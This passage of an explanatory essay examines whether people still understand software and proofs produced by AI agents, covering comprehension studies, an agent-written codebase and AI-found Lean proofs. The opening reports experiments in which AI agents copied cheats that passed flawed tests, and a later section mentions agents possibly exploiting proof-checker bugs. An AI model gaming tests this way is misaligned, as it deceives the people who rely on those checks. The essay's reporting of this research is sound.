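In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that a recorded cheat can influence later agents in two ways. An "accepted" label works as permission, and even a rejected cheat gives them a method, since it shows a program that passes when every honest one has failed.

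Warnings from honest teammates worked if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat the system had not labelled, but 82% copied one it had already accepted. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes tests the agents can't see.

Hutchins's simulated groups went wrong in a similar way when their members influenced each other too early. The open bridge of the *Palau* helped sailors catch one another's mistakes, whereas Vaid's shared record, though just as open, passed on approval along with the mistakes.

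In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, every task had the same kind of flaw, and most of the agents ran on a single model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it was shown an accepted cheat, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A team therefore can't tell from these results whether its own agents would copy cheats.

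### Learning

If agents took the bearings on a ship like the *Palau*, the next plotter would not know from experience how bearings go wrong. In the shop, junior engineers read logs, answer complaints about refunds and fix small faults. This work is also the easiest to hand to an agent, and an engineer who has never done it may not notice when the agent's answer is odd.

Some evidence suggests that young people are getting fewer such jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined US payroll records up to mid-2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison controls for changes that affected a whole firm, but it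 cannot prove that AI was the cause. The records also don't measure what workers learn, and a junior who keeps the job but passes every task to an agent may learn as little as one who was never hired.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *AI as Part of Self* that people lose skills by delegating without deciding what to keep, not simply by delegating. People still had to judge the results when writing and calculators took over mental work, but AI can now do some of the judging. Their claim about skill loss is an argument, not a finding, but it suggests that people should keep practising some of the work they delegate. The Navy still has crews practise without GPS, and a shop could have junior engineers diagnose some faults before they see the agent's answer.

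That would preserve what engineers know about payments, but it wouldn't teach them how agents go wrong. Sailors learned what errors people make in junior posts by serving in those posts themselves. Engineers have never been language models, so they can learn an agent's typical errors only by testing it and keeping a record. Some of that knowledge goes out of date when the company that makes the model replaces it.

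### Division of labour

On the night of the double refunds, the agent and the engineers each supplied part of the explanation. Suppose the shop then gives the agent the contract, the bank's manuals and permission to make changes. The next time a refund goes out twice, the agent finds the cause, fixes it and writes a report that the engineers approve without studying.

On Boyd's account, the team no longer understands its payment system because the reliance is no longer mutual. The engineers need the agent, but it can work without them, just as the bodybuilder can pull the rope without the three people who hold it. If understanding consists of abilities, the agent may understand the system, but the team doesn't share that understanding. If Searle is right, the agent doesn't understand it either. Khalifa and Goldberg would say that the agent has put the engineers in a position to understand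 the system, but that they haven't done so.

The change would not show in the shop's results, because refunds go out correctly either way. It could also happen in small, sensible steps, as engineers stop writing the code, then stop reading it closely, and finally stop asking why a repair worked.

The case that agents will increase understanding is equally good. The engineers did not understand the whole system before the agent came, and as the system grows, each of them has more interfaces to learn, even if the shop keeps hiring. They run out of time, and charts and manuals cover only the questions that someone thought to write down. An agent can read the programs on both sides of every interface, and several agents can share the reading. An agent that compared the refunds program with the stock program could discover that the shop no longer has the kettle before a customer orders it.

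Agents might also have helped with the *Royal Majesty*. An agent could have found the mismatch between the receiver's specifications and the autopilot's, but only if it had access to both and someone asked it to compare them.

The agent can also explain what it finds and adapt the explanation to the listener, as a human colleague can but a chart can't. It can describe the kettle problem to the refunds engineer in terms of refunds and to the stock engineer in terms of stock. If both engineers can restate the explanation and use it to predict what a new rule would do, they understand an interface that nobody understood before.

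Clark takes the hopeful side in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that people have always built hybrid thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that the fear that a new tool will weaken the mind is at least as old as Plato's complaint about writing. His evidence includes the board game Go, where people's moves became more original after programs began to beat the best human players, and not only because people copied the programs. Players seem to have learned from the programs that whole areas of the game were worth exploring. Clark also thinks people will need to become much better at judging when to trust an AI system.

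The advice to be careful is hard to reconcile with the idea that the system becomes part of one's mind, because Otto did not check his notebook. Clark's 2015 article suggests that both can hold at different times, since people examine a new tool carefully at first and later use it without thinking. That works for a tool that stays the same, such as a notebook or a nomogram, but the careful stage may never end with models that change every few months.

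Go professionals also cannot consult a program during a match, so they must understand its ideas to use them, whereas the shop's engineers can ask the agent again whenever they need to. If the shop wants its engineers to learn from the agent as Go players learned from programs, it could ask them to predict, before the agent answers, whether a new bank would bring the double refunds back.

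## Who understands software written by AI agents

Nobody at the shop can say why the payment program waits thirty seconds before repeating a request to the bank, because an AI agent chose the number. When people wrote programs by hand, their colleagues could usually ask whoever had made such a choice, at least until that person left.

### The theory of a program

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argues that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the program's text and documents are secondary. He calls this knowledge a theory, in a sense he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can:

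- say what each part of the program corresponds to in the outside world
- say why each part is the way it is
- see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and change the program to fit.

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The original programmers gave them the annotated code, full documentation and personal advice. Even so, in several of its main proposals, the second group ignored features that the documentation discussed at length and added patches that would have ruined the design's simplicity. The original group noticed immediately and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without any such advice. After about ten years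 the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it ineffective.

Naur concludes that documents cannot fully convey a theory. To change a program well, somebody has to see that a new demand is like an old one, and he thinks nobody can write down the criteria for that likeness, just as nobody can for recognising a face or a tune. New programmers therefore have to work alongside people who already have the theory. Naur says a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may still produce useful results, and its death shows only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He thinks a program cannot be revived from its documents alone, and advises a new team to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

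In the compiler case, good documents were not enough for one motivated group. That doesn't prove they would never be enough for any reader, so Naur's general conclusion rests on the argument about likeness.

### Agents that can read everything

An agent can read all of the shop's code and records much faster than an engineer could. Naur would not have taken access alone as proof of understanding, because the second compiler group had access too. But his argument about likeness does not rule out understanding by agents. Neural networks recognise faces and tunes without being given the criteria, so a network might also recognise that a new bank's delay resembles a problem the program already handles.

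Working changes aren't enough to show that agents do this well, because a change can work and still damage the design. Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *The Vibe Paradox*, cite research on projects that adopted Cursor, a coding tool with a built-in agent. The projects sped up for a while, but their code showed lasting increases in complexity and in warnings from automatic checks. This resembles the compiler's decline, although code can also become more complex because it does more.

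An agent can't read a reason that nobody recorded. If the agent that chose the thirty-second wait left no note, another agent will find only the number and can only reconstruct a plausible reason for it. Naur expected the same of people, and warned that a revived theory might differ from the original and conflict with the program's text. This may not matter for the thirty-second wait, as long as the reconstruction correctly predicts what happens when a bank takes longer. It matters much more for a rule based on a promise the shop once made to a supplier, because the promise can't be worked out from the code.

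Agents also make it easier to follow Naur's advice to start again. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) suggests that a team that no longer understands a feature could have an agent rebuild it in a different way, and regain its understanding in the process.

Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, disagrees with Naur about where a program's theory resides. Naur places it in the mind of each programmer, while Storey's *Cognitive Debt Revisited* (2026) describes it as spread across people, documents, tests, conversations, tools and, increasingly, AI agents. If Storey is right, a team that deletes its old chat logs loses part of its theory. On Naur's view, the team loses only something that could have helped a person form one, and a program that agents wrote and no engineer has studied has been dead, in his sense, from the start.

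### Comprehension debt

Comprehension debt is the part of a program's code that its team cannot explain. Sanglé-Ferrière (2025), in *The real problem with AI coding*, credits the term to Jason Gorman, founder of the software firm Codemanship. jduncan (2025), in *Comprehension Debt*, quotes Gorman as saying that it occurs "when teams produce code faster than they can understand it". The programmer Ward Cunningham had already compared releasing immature code to going into debt in 1992, because the team gains speed now but has more work later.

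Others use the term "cognitive debt" in different senses. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues used it in 2025 to describe what happened to people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. Brain recordings of these people showed weaker connectivity than recordings of people who wrote without it. Storey uses the term to mean a team's gradual loss of shared understanding.

Writers also disagree about what to measure the debt against. The software engineer Addy Osmani, in *Comprehension Debt* (2026), compares all the code that exists with the part that anyone understands. Tavantzis and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, compare what a person or team understands with what their present or future work requires them to understand. A routine in the shop's code that prints dates correctly and that nobody has opened in years counts as debt under Osmani's definition, but under the second definition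 it doesn't count until somebody has to change it. The second definition is closer to what Naur cared about but harder to apply, because a team rarely knows in advance which parts it will need to change.

Storey saw the problem in a course on entrepreneurship. By the eighth week, one team of students could no longer make simple changes to its product without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain decisions or how the parts were meant to work together, and they had not written the reasons down. Storey calls these missing records intent debt, to distinguish them from what people have forgotten or never knew. At the shop, nobody knows the reason for the thirty-second wait, and there is no record of it. A one-line note from the agent would have provided at least the record.

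### How well programmers know code they did not write

At the University of Rostock, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig tested 35 people, including students, academic staff and professional developers (*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, 2026). Each person worked with three small Java programming tasks, such as calculating an invoice. They wrote one solution themselves and another with help from an AI chat. For the remaining task, they first read only the description and later received a finished solution. The researchers varied which task went with which condition.

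The participants did not know that their understanding would be tested. The researchers planted four errors in each solution a participant had produced and five in the one they handed over, then asked the participant to find them without any aids.

| Code | Errors found | Time spent searching | Time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Written with the AI chat | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
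| Handed over | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

The times in the last column are statistical estimates adjusted for task, order and skill. All three differ significantly from one another, though the difference between self-written and chat-assisted code is barely significant.

People who used the chat therefore understood their code less well than people who wrote their own, but much better than people who had never seen it. They wrote a solution about ten minutes faster, averaging 14 minutes and 31 seconds with the chat and 24 minutes and 41 seconds without it. They then took about thirty seconds longer to search for errors and missed more of them.

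Memory explains part of the gap. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own solutions, compared with 34% in the chat-assisted ones. Someone who remembers typing a plus sign can spot a minus sign without thinking about what the program does. The study tested people within the same session, and this advantage would probably fade after a few months.

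People who kept more of the chat's code and pasted more of the task description into their requests also took longer to find each error. Ten participants admitted checking the chat's code only superficially, and one called it "a problem for my future self". Of the 33 people who rated their understanding, 18 gave both solutions the same score and 12 rated their own code higher. These ratings broadly agreed with the test results.

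Each task required only a single method, a short named piece of a program, and the chat ran on a fairly small model. The chat could not edit files, so the participants still had to read its answers and fit them into the program.

#### When an agent does the writing

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board, where each player places two symbols per turn. Half the students used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that could not see their code and was supposed to give only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the program themselves.

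The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements. Then all the students answered twelve questions about their own code, without access to it apart from the pieces that the questions showed:

| Question | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces is yours? | 59% | 96% |
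| What is this piece for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap is the least surprising, because nobody recognises code they have neither written nor read, and a student who guessed between the two pieces would be right half the time. The question about purpose is better evidence of a loss of understanding, because students often could not say what the code did even though they could see it.

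There was no gap on the question about changes, which is the closest of the four to grasping and to Naur's third ability. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves but not how the code produces that behaviour.

Finally, the students had twenty minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their game, with only the restricted chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. In the researchers' statistical model, the agent's users gained about 18 percentage points from starting with better code and lost about 20 from understanding it less. The model assumes that understanding caused the difference in scores, which the experiment did not test directly.

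Students who approved the agent's changes file by file understood more (78%) than those who let changes through automatically (62%). This is weak evidence that careful approval helps, because each group had only six or seven students and the careful ones had also done better on a quiz before the experiment. Most of the agent's users preferred it, although they realised that they understood less.

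#### Learning something new

A gap in understanding one program may carry over to the next if the engineer is still learning the tools. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software engineers work with a programming library that was new to them. As Osmani recounts, those with an AI assistant took about as long as those without, but scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67%. The scores differed most on questions about finding faults. Among the engineers with the assistant, those who had it write code for them scored below 40%, while those who asked it about concepts scored above 65%.

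The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked it questions may already have been better learners. The overall 17-point gap doesn't have this problem, because engineers were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant.

Two smaller studies found less of a difference. Oertel and colleagues summarise an experiment by Qiao and colleagues in which 15 people worked on an existing program. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, improved their performance but did not change how well they understood the program. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension among 21 people, though those who let the AI lead struggled when they had to work without it. With so few participants, either study could have missed a moderate effect.

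### Checking the program instead of the code

Comprehension tests show what people know afterwards, but not what they did while the agent was working. Schutz and colleagues recorded the screens and brain activity of 11 students, each in two sessions of twenty minutes. In one session the student used an AI chat and in the other an agent, once on a project of their own and once on an unfamiliar program. The researchers divided the work into cycles, each running from one request to the AI to the next, and counted how often the students looked at the code:

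| | With the chat | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read code, own project | 73% of cycles | 29% |
| Read code, unfamiliar program | 62% | 34% |
| Looked at the running program, both projects | 47% | 83% |

When using the chat, students typically read the AI's answer and then the code, but with the agent they most often went directly from the request to the running program. They asked how the code worked, or what code to write and where to put it, in nearly half of their requests to the chat, compared with 6% of their requests to the agent.

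The researchers recorded brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which uses sensors on the scalp. The usual signs of mental effort were higher with the agent than with the chat, which contradicts the idea that delegating is restful. But the researchers did not test this difference statistically, and one combination of tool and project had usable recordings from only three people. The counts of who read what are more reliable, and the overall drop in reading code was statistically significant even in this small group.

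Schutz and colleagues did not measure comprehension. Students who read less code presumably knew less about it, but they spent more time watching what the program did. That would fit the noughts-and-crosses experiment, where the agent's users could predict the effects of a change but often could not say what a piece of code was for. A shopkeeper may only need to predict those effects, but an engineer who has to find out why two refunds went out needs to know what happens between the request and the result, much of which never appears on the screen.

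### Output, surveys and a first-hand account

Evidence from companies covers far more people but is less informative about what they understand. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that faster work need not immediately produce more bad changes, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers understood what they approved. Teams reverse a change when somebody notices a problem, and the compiler's decline took years to become obvious.

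Osmani argues that review used to spread knowledge because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. With an agent, the junior can produce code faster than the senior can read it. Approval is then no longer a sign that anyone but the agent has understood the change, even though the record looks the same.

A survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes similarly found that agents had made it faster to produce code, but that debugging, comprehension and maintenance had become the main bottleneck, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Undo, which commissioned the survey, sells tools for finding the causes of software faults, so it benefits if customers believe this. The survey also relies on what people report and doesn't measure what they can explain.

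Practitioners reported similar problems in the discussions that Tavantzis and colleagues studied. They noticed gaps in their understanding when they had to change or explain code, which is when Naur said the death of a program becomes visible.

A team can overlook such gaps when one member relays an agent's answers. In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026), an engineer at a large technology company, admits to pasting colleagues' technical questions into an agent, sometimes during meetings, and passing on its answers in slightly more human language. The colleagues presumably conclude that Malouf knows the subject, and will ask again. Their transactive memory then includes Malouf as a source on the subject, although Malouf has to ask the agent each time. They may get correct answers for months, but they will overestimate how many people could help them if the agent were unavailable or mistaken.

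### A codebase written entirely by agents

In February 2026 OpenAI described a project that went further than any of these. In *Harness engineering*, OpenAI engineer Ryan Lopopolo recounts how a team of three engineers, later seven, built a software product without writing any code by hand. They directed the company's coding agent, Codex, which wrote the program, its tests, its documentation and the team's internal tools. The repository was empty in August 2025. Five months later it held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. People inside OpenAI used the product every day.

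The team kept its design knowledge in the repository, next to the code. At first it put all its instructions for Codex in one long file, but this left too little room for the task and soon went out of date. The team replaced it with a table of contents of about a hundred lines, which pointed to a folder of design documents, plans and principles. Automatic checks rejected code that broke the main design rules, and an agent regularly searched for documents that no longer matched the program and proposed corrections.

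The team wrote these documents mainly for Codex, though people could read them too. Lopopolo argues that anything an agent can't access while it works effectively doesn't exist for it, including decisions the engineers made in a chat or only remember. He points out that the same would be true for someone who joined the team three months later. The code did not have to suit human taste as long as it was correct and future agents could work with it.

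The engineers did not have to review every change, and agents came to do most of the reviews. The people decided what to build, turned users' complaints into requirements and judged whether the result was good enough. When Codex failed, they had to work out what was missing, such as a tool, rule or document, and have Codex add it. This takes considerable knowledge of the product and of how agents go wrong, but not of each line of code.

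The project does not refute Naur, even though the team put into documents what he thought documents could not hold and the program kept growing. His claim is about what happens after the people who set a program's direction leave, and here they were still present. To test it, OpenAI would have to give the repository to new engineers with new agents and see whether they could extend the product without spoiling its design. Lopopolo says the team does not yet know how well the design of such a program will hold up over several years. OpenAI, which sells Codex, did not report any test of what its engineers could explain.

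### Testing the team together with its agents

The experiments on comprehension all tested individuals after limiting or removing their access to AI. This is a sensible way to find out what a person has learned, but it shows little about how well the person and the AI understand the software together. Similarly, two pilots would do badly if asked for the landing speeds without their booklet and speed markers, but that would show little about how well they keep track of the speeds with those tools.

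Testing Storey's view that the theory is spread over people, records and agents would take a different experiment. Researchers could give several teams the same large program written by agents, along with its records and the agents themselves. Each team would try to explain faults it had never seen and predict the effects of changes, such as a move to a slower bank. The researchers would then remove one engineer, the design documents or the model behind the agents, and repeat the test. If scores dropped sharply whichever part they removed, the understanding would depend on the combination. If scores dropped only when a certain engineer left, that engineer would hold most of the understanding.

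None of these studies tested a team together with its agents, so nobody knows whether a team whose members score badly individually would also score badly when tested that way. It might do much better, because the agent can supply what each engineer has missed. It might also do worse than its members expect if several of them are repeating the same agent's answers.

Storey treats a program change that produces a result the person making it didn't expect as a reliable sign of lost understanding. Companies could start with a simpler measure based on this, in which teams write down a prediction before each important change and count how often they are wrong. Engineers would have to write their predictions before seeing the agent's to learn how much of the prediction came from the agent.

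## Whether a verified result needs a person who understands it

The shop's engineers have two reasons to study a program that an agent wrote. It may contain mistakes, and they will need to know how it works when they change it. These reasons are hard to separate in software, because reading the code is one way to find its faults. They can be separated in mathematics, where a computer can confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody has read it. The question is then what a person who understood the proof would add.

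### What a proof checker establishes

A formal proof is a list of statements, as Nesterov explains in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026). Each statement either is an axiom, which needs no proof, or follows from two earlier ones of the form "A" and "if A, then B". For example, "196 is even" follows from "14 is even" and "if 14 is even, then 196 is even". Checking the list takes no insight. Someone who had never heard of even numbers could do it by comparing the shapes of the words, as Searle imagined doing with Chinese symbols.

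Lean is a programming language in which people or AI agents can write both a theorem and its proof. Its logic differs from Nesterov's simple version, but its kernel, the small program that checks proofs, also accepts a step only if a fixed rule allows it. Mathematicians use Lean more than any similar language, and Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, chose it mainly for Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

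In November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists them:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it?
3. Does the code prove the theorem it states?
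4. Does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel?

Software can do most of the work on the last three. The first depends on what somebody meant. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. His short piece of Lean code seems to express this, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the coded statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement and would reject only attempts to prove it.

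The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose somebody wants to prove a deep fact about prime numbers but accidentally restricts the formal statement to even primes greater than 2. There are no such primes, so the statement is trivially true, and the kernel will accept a very short proof of it. The proof is correct but doesn't establish the intended fact, and only someone who understands the statement can see why.

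The fourth question became urgent in 2026, when AI models got much better at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, although Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not seen an agent try this unprompted. Under his supervision, Claude wrote a new checker, con-leche, and proved it consistent, assuming standard set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, points out that a bug in the compiler, the program that turns con-leche into machine instructions, could still cause an error. Lean therefore also comes with a version in another language, Rust, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug. Two such checkers are much closer to independent than two language models are.

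### Proofs that no one person could check

Long before language models, mathematicians had to distinguish a correct proof from one that people understand. The four-colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and using a computer to check them. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof checker verified from start to finish. This settled any remaining doubt about the computer's part in the proof but gave people no simpler explanation of why four colours are enough.

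The proof of the classification of finite simple groups was hard for readers to follow even though it involved no computer. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification sorts them into a few infinite families and 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the proof over several decades, and it runs to more than 10,000 pages. Many of them considered it finished in the 1980s, but one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004 with more than a thousand additional pages. Like the physicists who measured charmed particles, people who used the classification took most of it on trust.

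In 2026 the company Axiom announced that its AI system had produced a proof of the classification in Lean. To know that the statement is right, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of all the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for some errors. If a definition described the wrong group, the true one would be missing from the list and the theorem would normally be false. But an extra entry might go unnoticed, because the theorem would still be true if it only requires every group to be on the list.

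The quality of such definitions is one reason not to rush formalization. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean, but they expect lasting damage if it is done badly.

William Thurston, a Fields Medalist, thought that mathematics had never aimed only at correctness. In a 1994 essay, he wrote that the controversy over the four-colour theorem came from people's continuing wish to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

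### The results of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The solution proves that a smooth outside force can make the equations "blow up", so that speeds become infinite. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), and a computer has checked the proof.

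On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, about 45% of them with Lean code. The next day it withdrew three, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, but in around 38 of these cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only one of its corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed more for the code, but a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the conjecture would have been mistaken, even if every line of the code was correct.

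The clearest example of proof being separated from understanding came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that it gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from the expected number. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. Alpöge estimated that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages. Reading it at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years.

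Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, had checked the proof by the following day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that both Lean's kernel and a separately written one accepted the proof. It also explains why the formal statements express the hypothesis. On 22 November, his guide for human readers, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

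Mathematicians can already use the result. For a century they have proved theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", and all of these now hold without the "if". To use them, mathematicians need to understand what the hypothesis states, but not why it is true. But they cannot yet apply the reasons elsewhere, for instance to judge which other problems the same method might solve. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, thinks the code almost certainly contains new links between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where in the 17 million lines to look.

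Other AI results were easier for people to understand. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the argument. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called it a "spectacular solution" in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026).

A polynomial map uses polynomials to turn one set of coordinates into another. The Jacobian conjecture was that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a second polynomial map can undo the first. A counterexample found with Claude refuted this in three or more dimensions. Confirming such a counterexample only requires calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Anyone who does this knows that the conjecture is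 false, but may have no idea how somebody could have come up with the map. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, written in July, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

Researchers outside OpenAI have also re-proved an AI result, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The result, which OpenAI published in October, is a faster way to multiply very large square matrices (tables of numbers). Doubling the width of the matrices makes the schoolbook method take eight times as many steps, but the new method only about 4.8 times as many.

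### What mathematicians disagree about

Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Artur Avila and 24 other Fields medallists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified over years of talks and discussions until students could learn them. AI companies that treat the problems as a benchmark get solutions without this process. The medallists fear that large numbers of true-or-false answers could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas, and that ideas conceived by AI will never be fully developed unless mathematicians are willing to work on them.

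They also point out that mathematicians often give students problems to develop their skills. Timothy Gowers, another Fields Medallist, gives an example in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026). At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began with cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125. Their differences are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the differences of those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next ones are all 6. He found that something similar happens with every power. This did not prove Fermat's theorem, but it helped him understand the topic much better when his teachers reached it years later, which a proof checker could not have done.

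Gowers nevertheless did not sign. He thinks some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while others want to understand so that they can solve problems, and that neither attitude is wrong. For the second group, an AI solution achieves the main aim.

The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) objects more strongly. It rejects OpenAI's assertion that the October release advances the subject, calls the release of over 700 files "a demonstration of power", and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. An advisory group, AGMAI, had already asked AI companies not to test advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) explains the norm that a paper's authors should understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Lean can replace the authors' own verification,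 but understanding and responsibility still need people, for the reasons that Koskinen and Peters debated in relation to trust in research groups.

Others welcome the results. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that mathematicians have always built on theorems they had not fully understood, and that the classification of finite simple groups is already more than any one mathematician can absorb. M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response, also agrees with the medallists about understanding, but points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. He also asks why AI should become excellent at proving theorems and remain bad at explaining them. In Proofs and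 Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, writes that he wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics but sees no point in keeping problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

Nguyen's comparison with the classification leaves out the fact that each part of that proof had an author who understood it and could answer questions about it. Alpöge guided Claude for months and presumably knows the overall strategy, but nobody has read all the code, so there may be long stretches that no person has ever understood. On Khalifa and Goldberg's view, saying that mathematicians understood the classification part by part was a convenient approximation, but saying the same of those stretches would be false.

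Doğan's question is harder to answer. If AI systems learn to explain their proofs well, people could understand far more mathematics. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", as has traditionally been done for new proofs. This would help whether or not AI systems learn to explain well, because somebody has to judge whether an explanation enables people to do anything new.

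### Four reasons to understand

The mathematicians' dispute is partly about what understanding is for. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) distinguish four reasons for wanting understanding and ask which would still hold if an AI system produced and verified its results more reliably than people could.

| Rationale | What understanding is for | Example | If results need no human correction |
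|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective agency | Deciding what to pursue | Someone compares careers and reconsiders their goals | Remains |
| Effective action | Reaching an agreed goal, and finding and repairing faults | An engineer finds out why a program fails | Largely disappears |
| Collective governance | Seeing who decides, who bears the risks and who is accountable | Residents discuss who would gain from a public investment | Remains |
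| Epistemic value | Understanding for its own sake | Someone studies an AI-generated proof out of curiosity | Remains |

Zhu and colleagues give the example of a community choosing between energy plans. The AI system's forecasts are good enough that nobody needs to correct them. The residents first favour the plan that produces the most electricity, then see how much land it would take and may change their minds. They could not have learned from a forecast how much they valued the land. When they disagree, they also need a fair way to decide, and that depends on understanding one another's reasons.

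The case is hypothetical, and Zhu and colleagues did not measure anyone's understanding. But the argument does not depend on measurements, because it shows that understanding has uses other than catching errors.

Understanding a verified theorem can still help people act effectively, because verifying a theorem is different from applying it. A theorem might guarantee that a method works for every network without loops. If an engineer uses the method on a network with a loop, the guarantee doesn't apply, and checking the proof won't reveal the mistake. To avoid it, the engineer has to understand the theorem's conditions, unless an AI system also checks that the network meets them.

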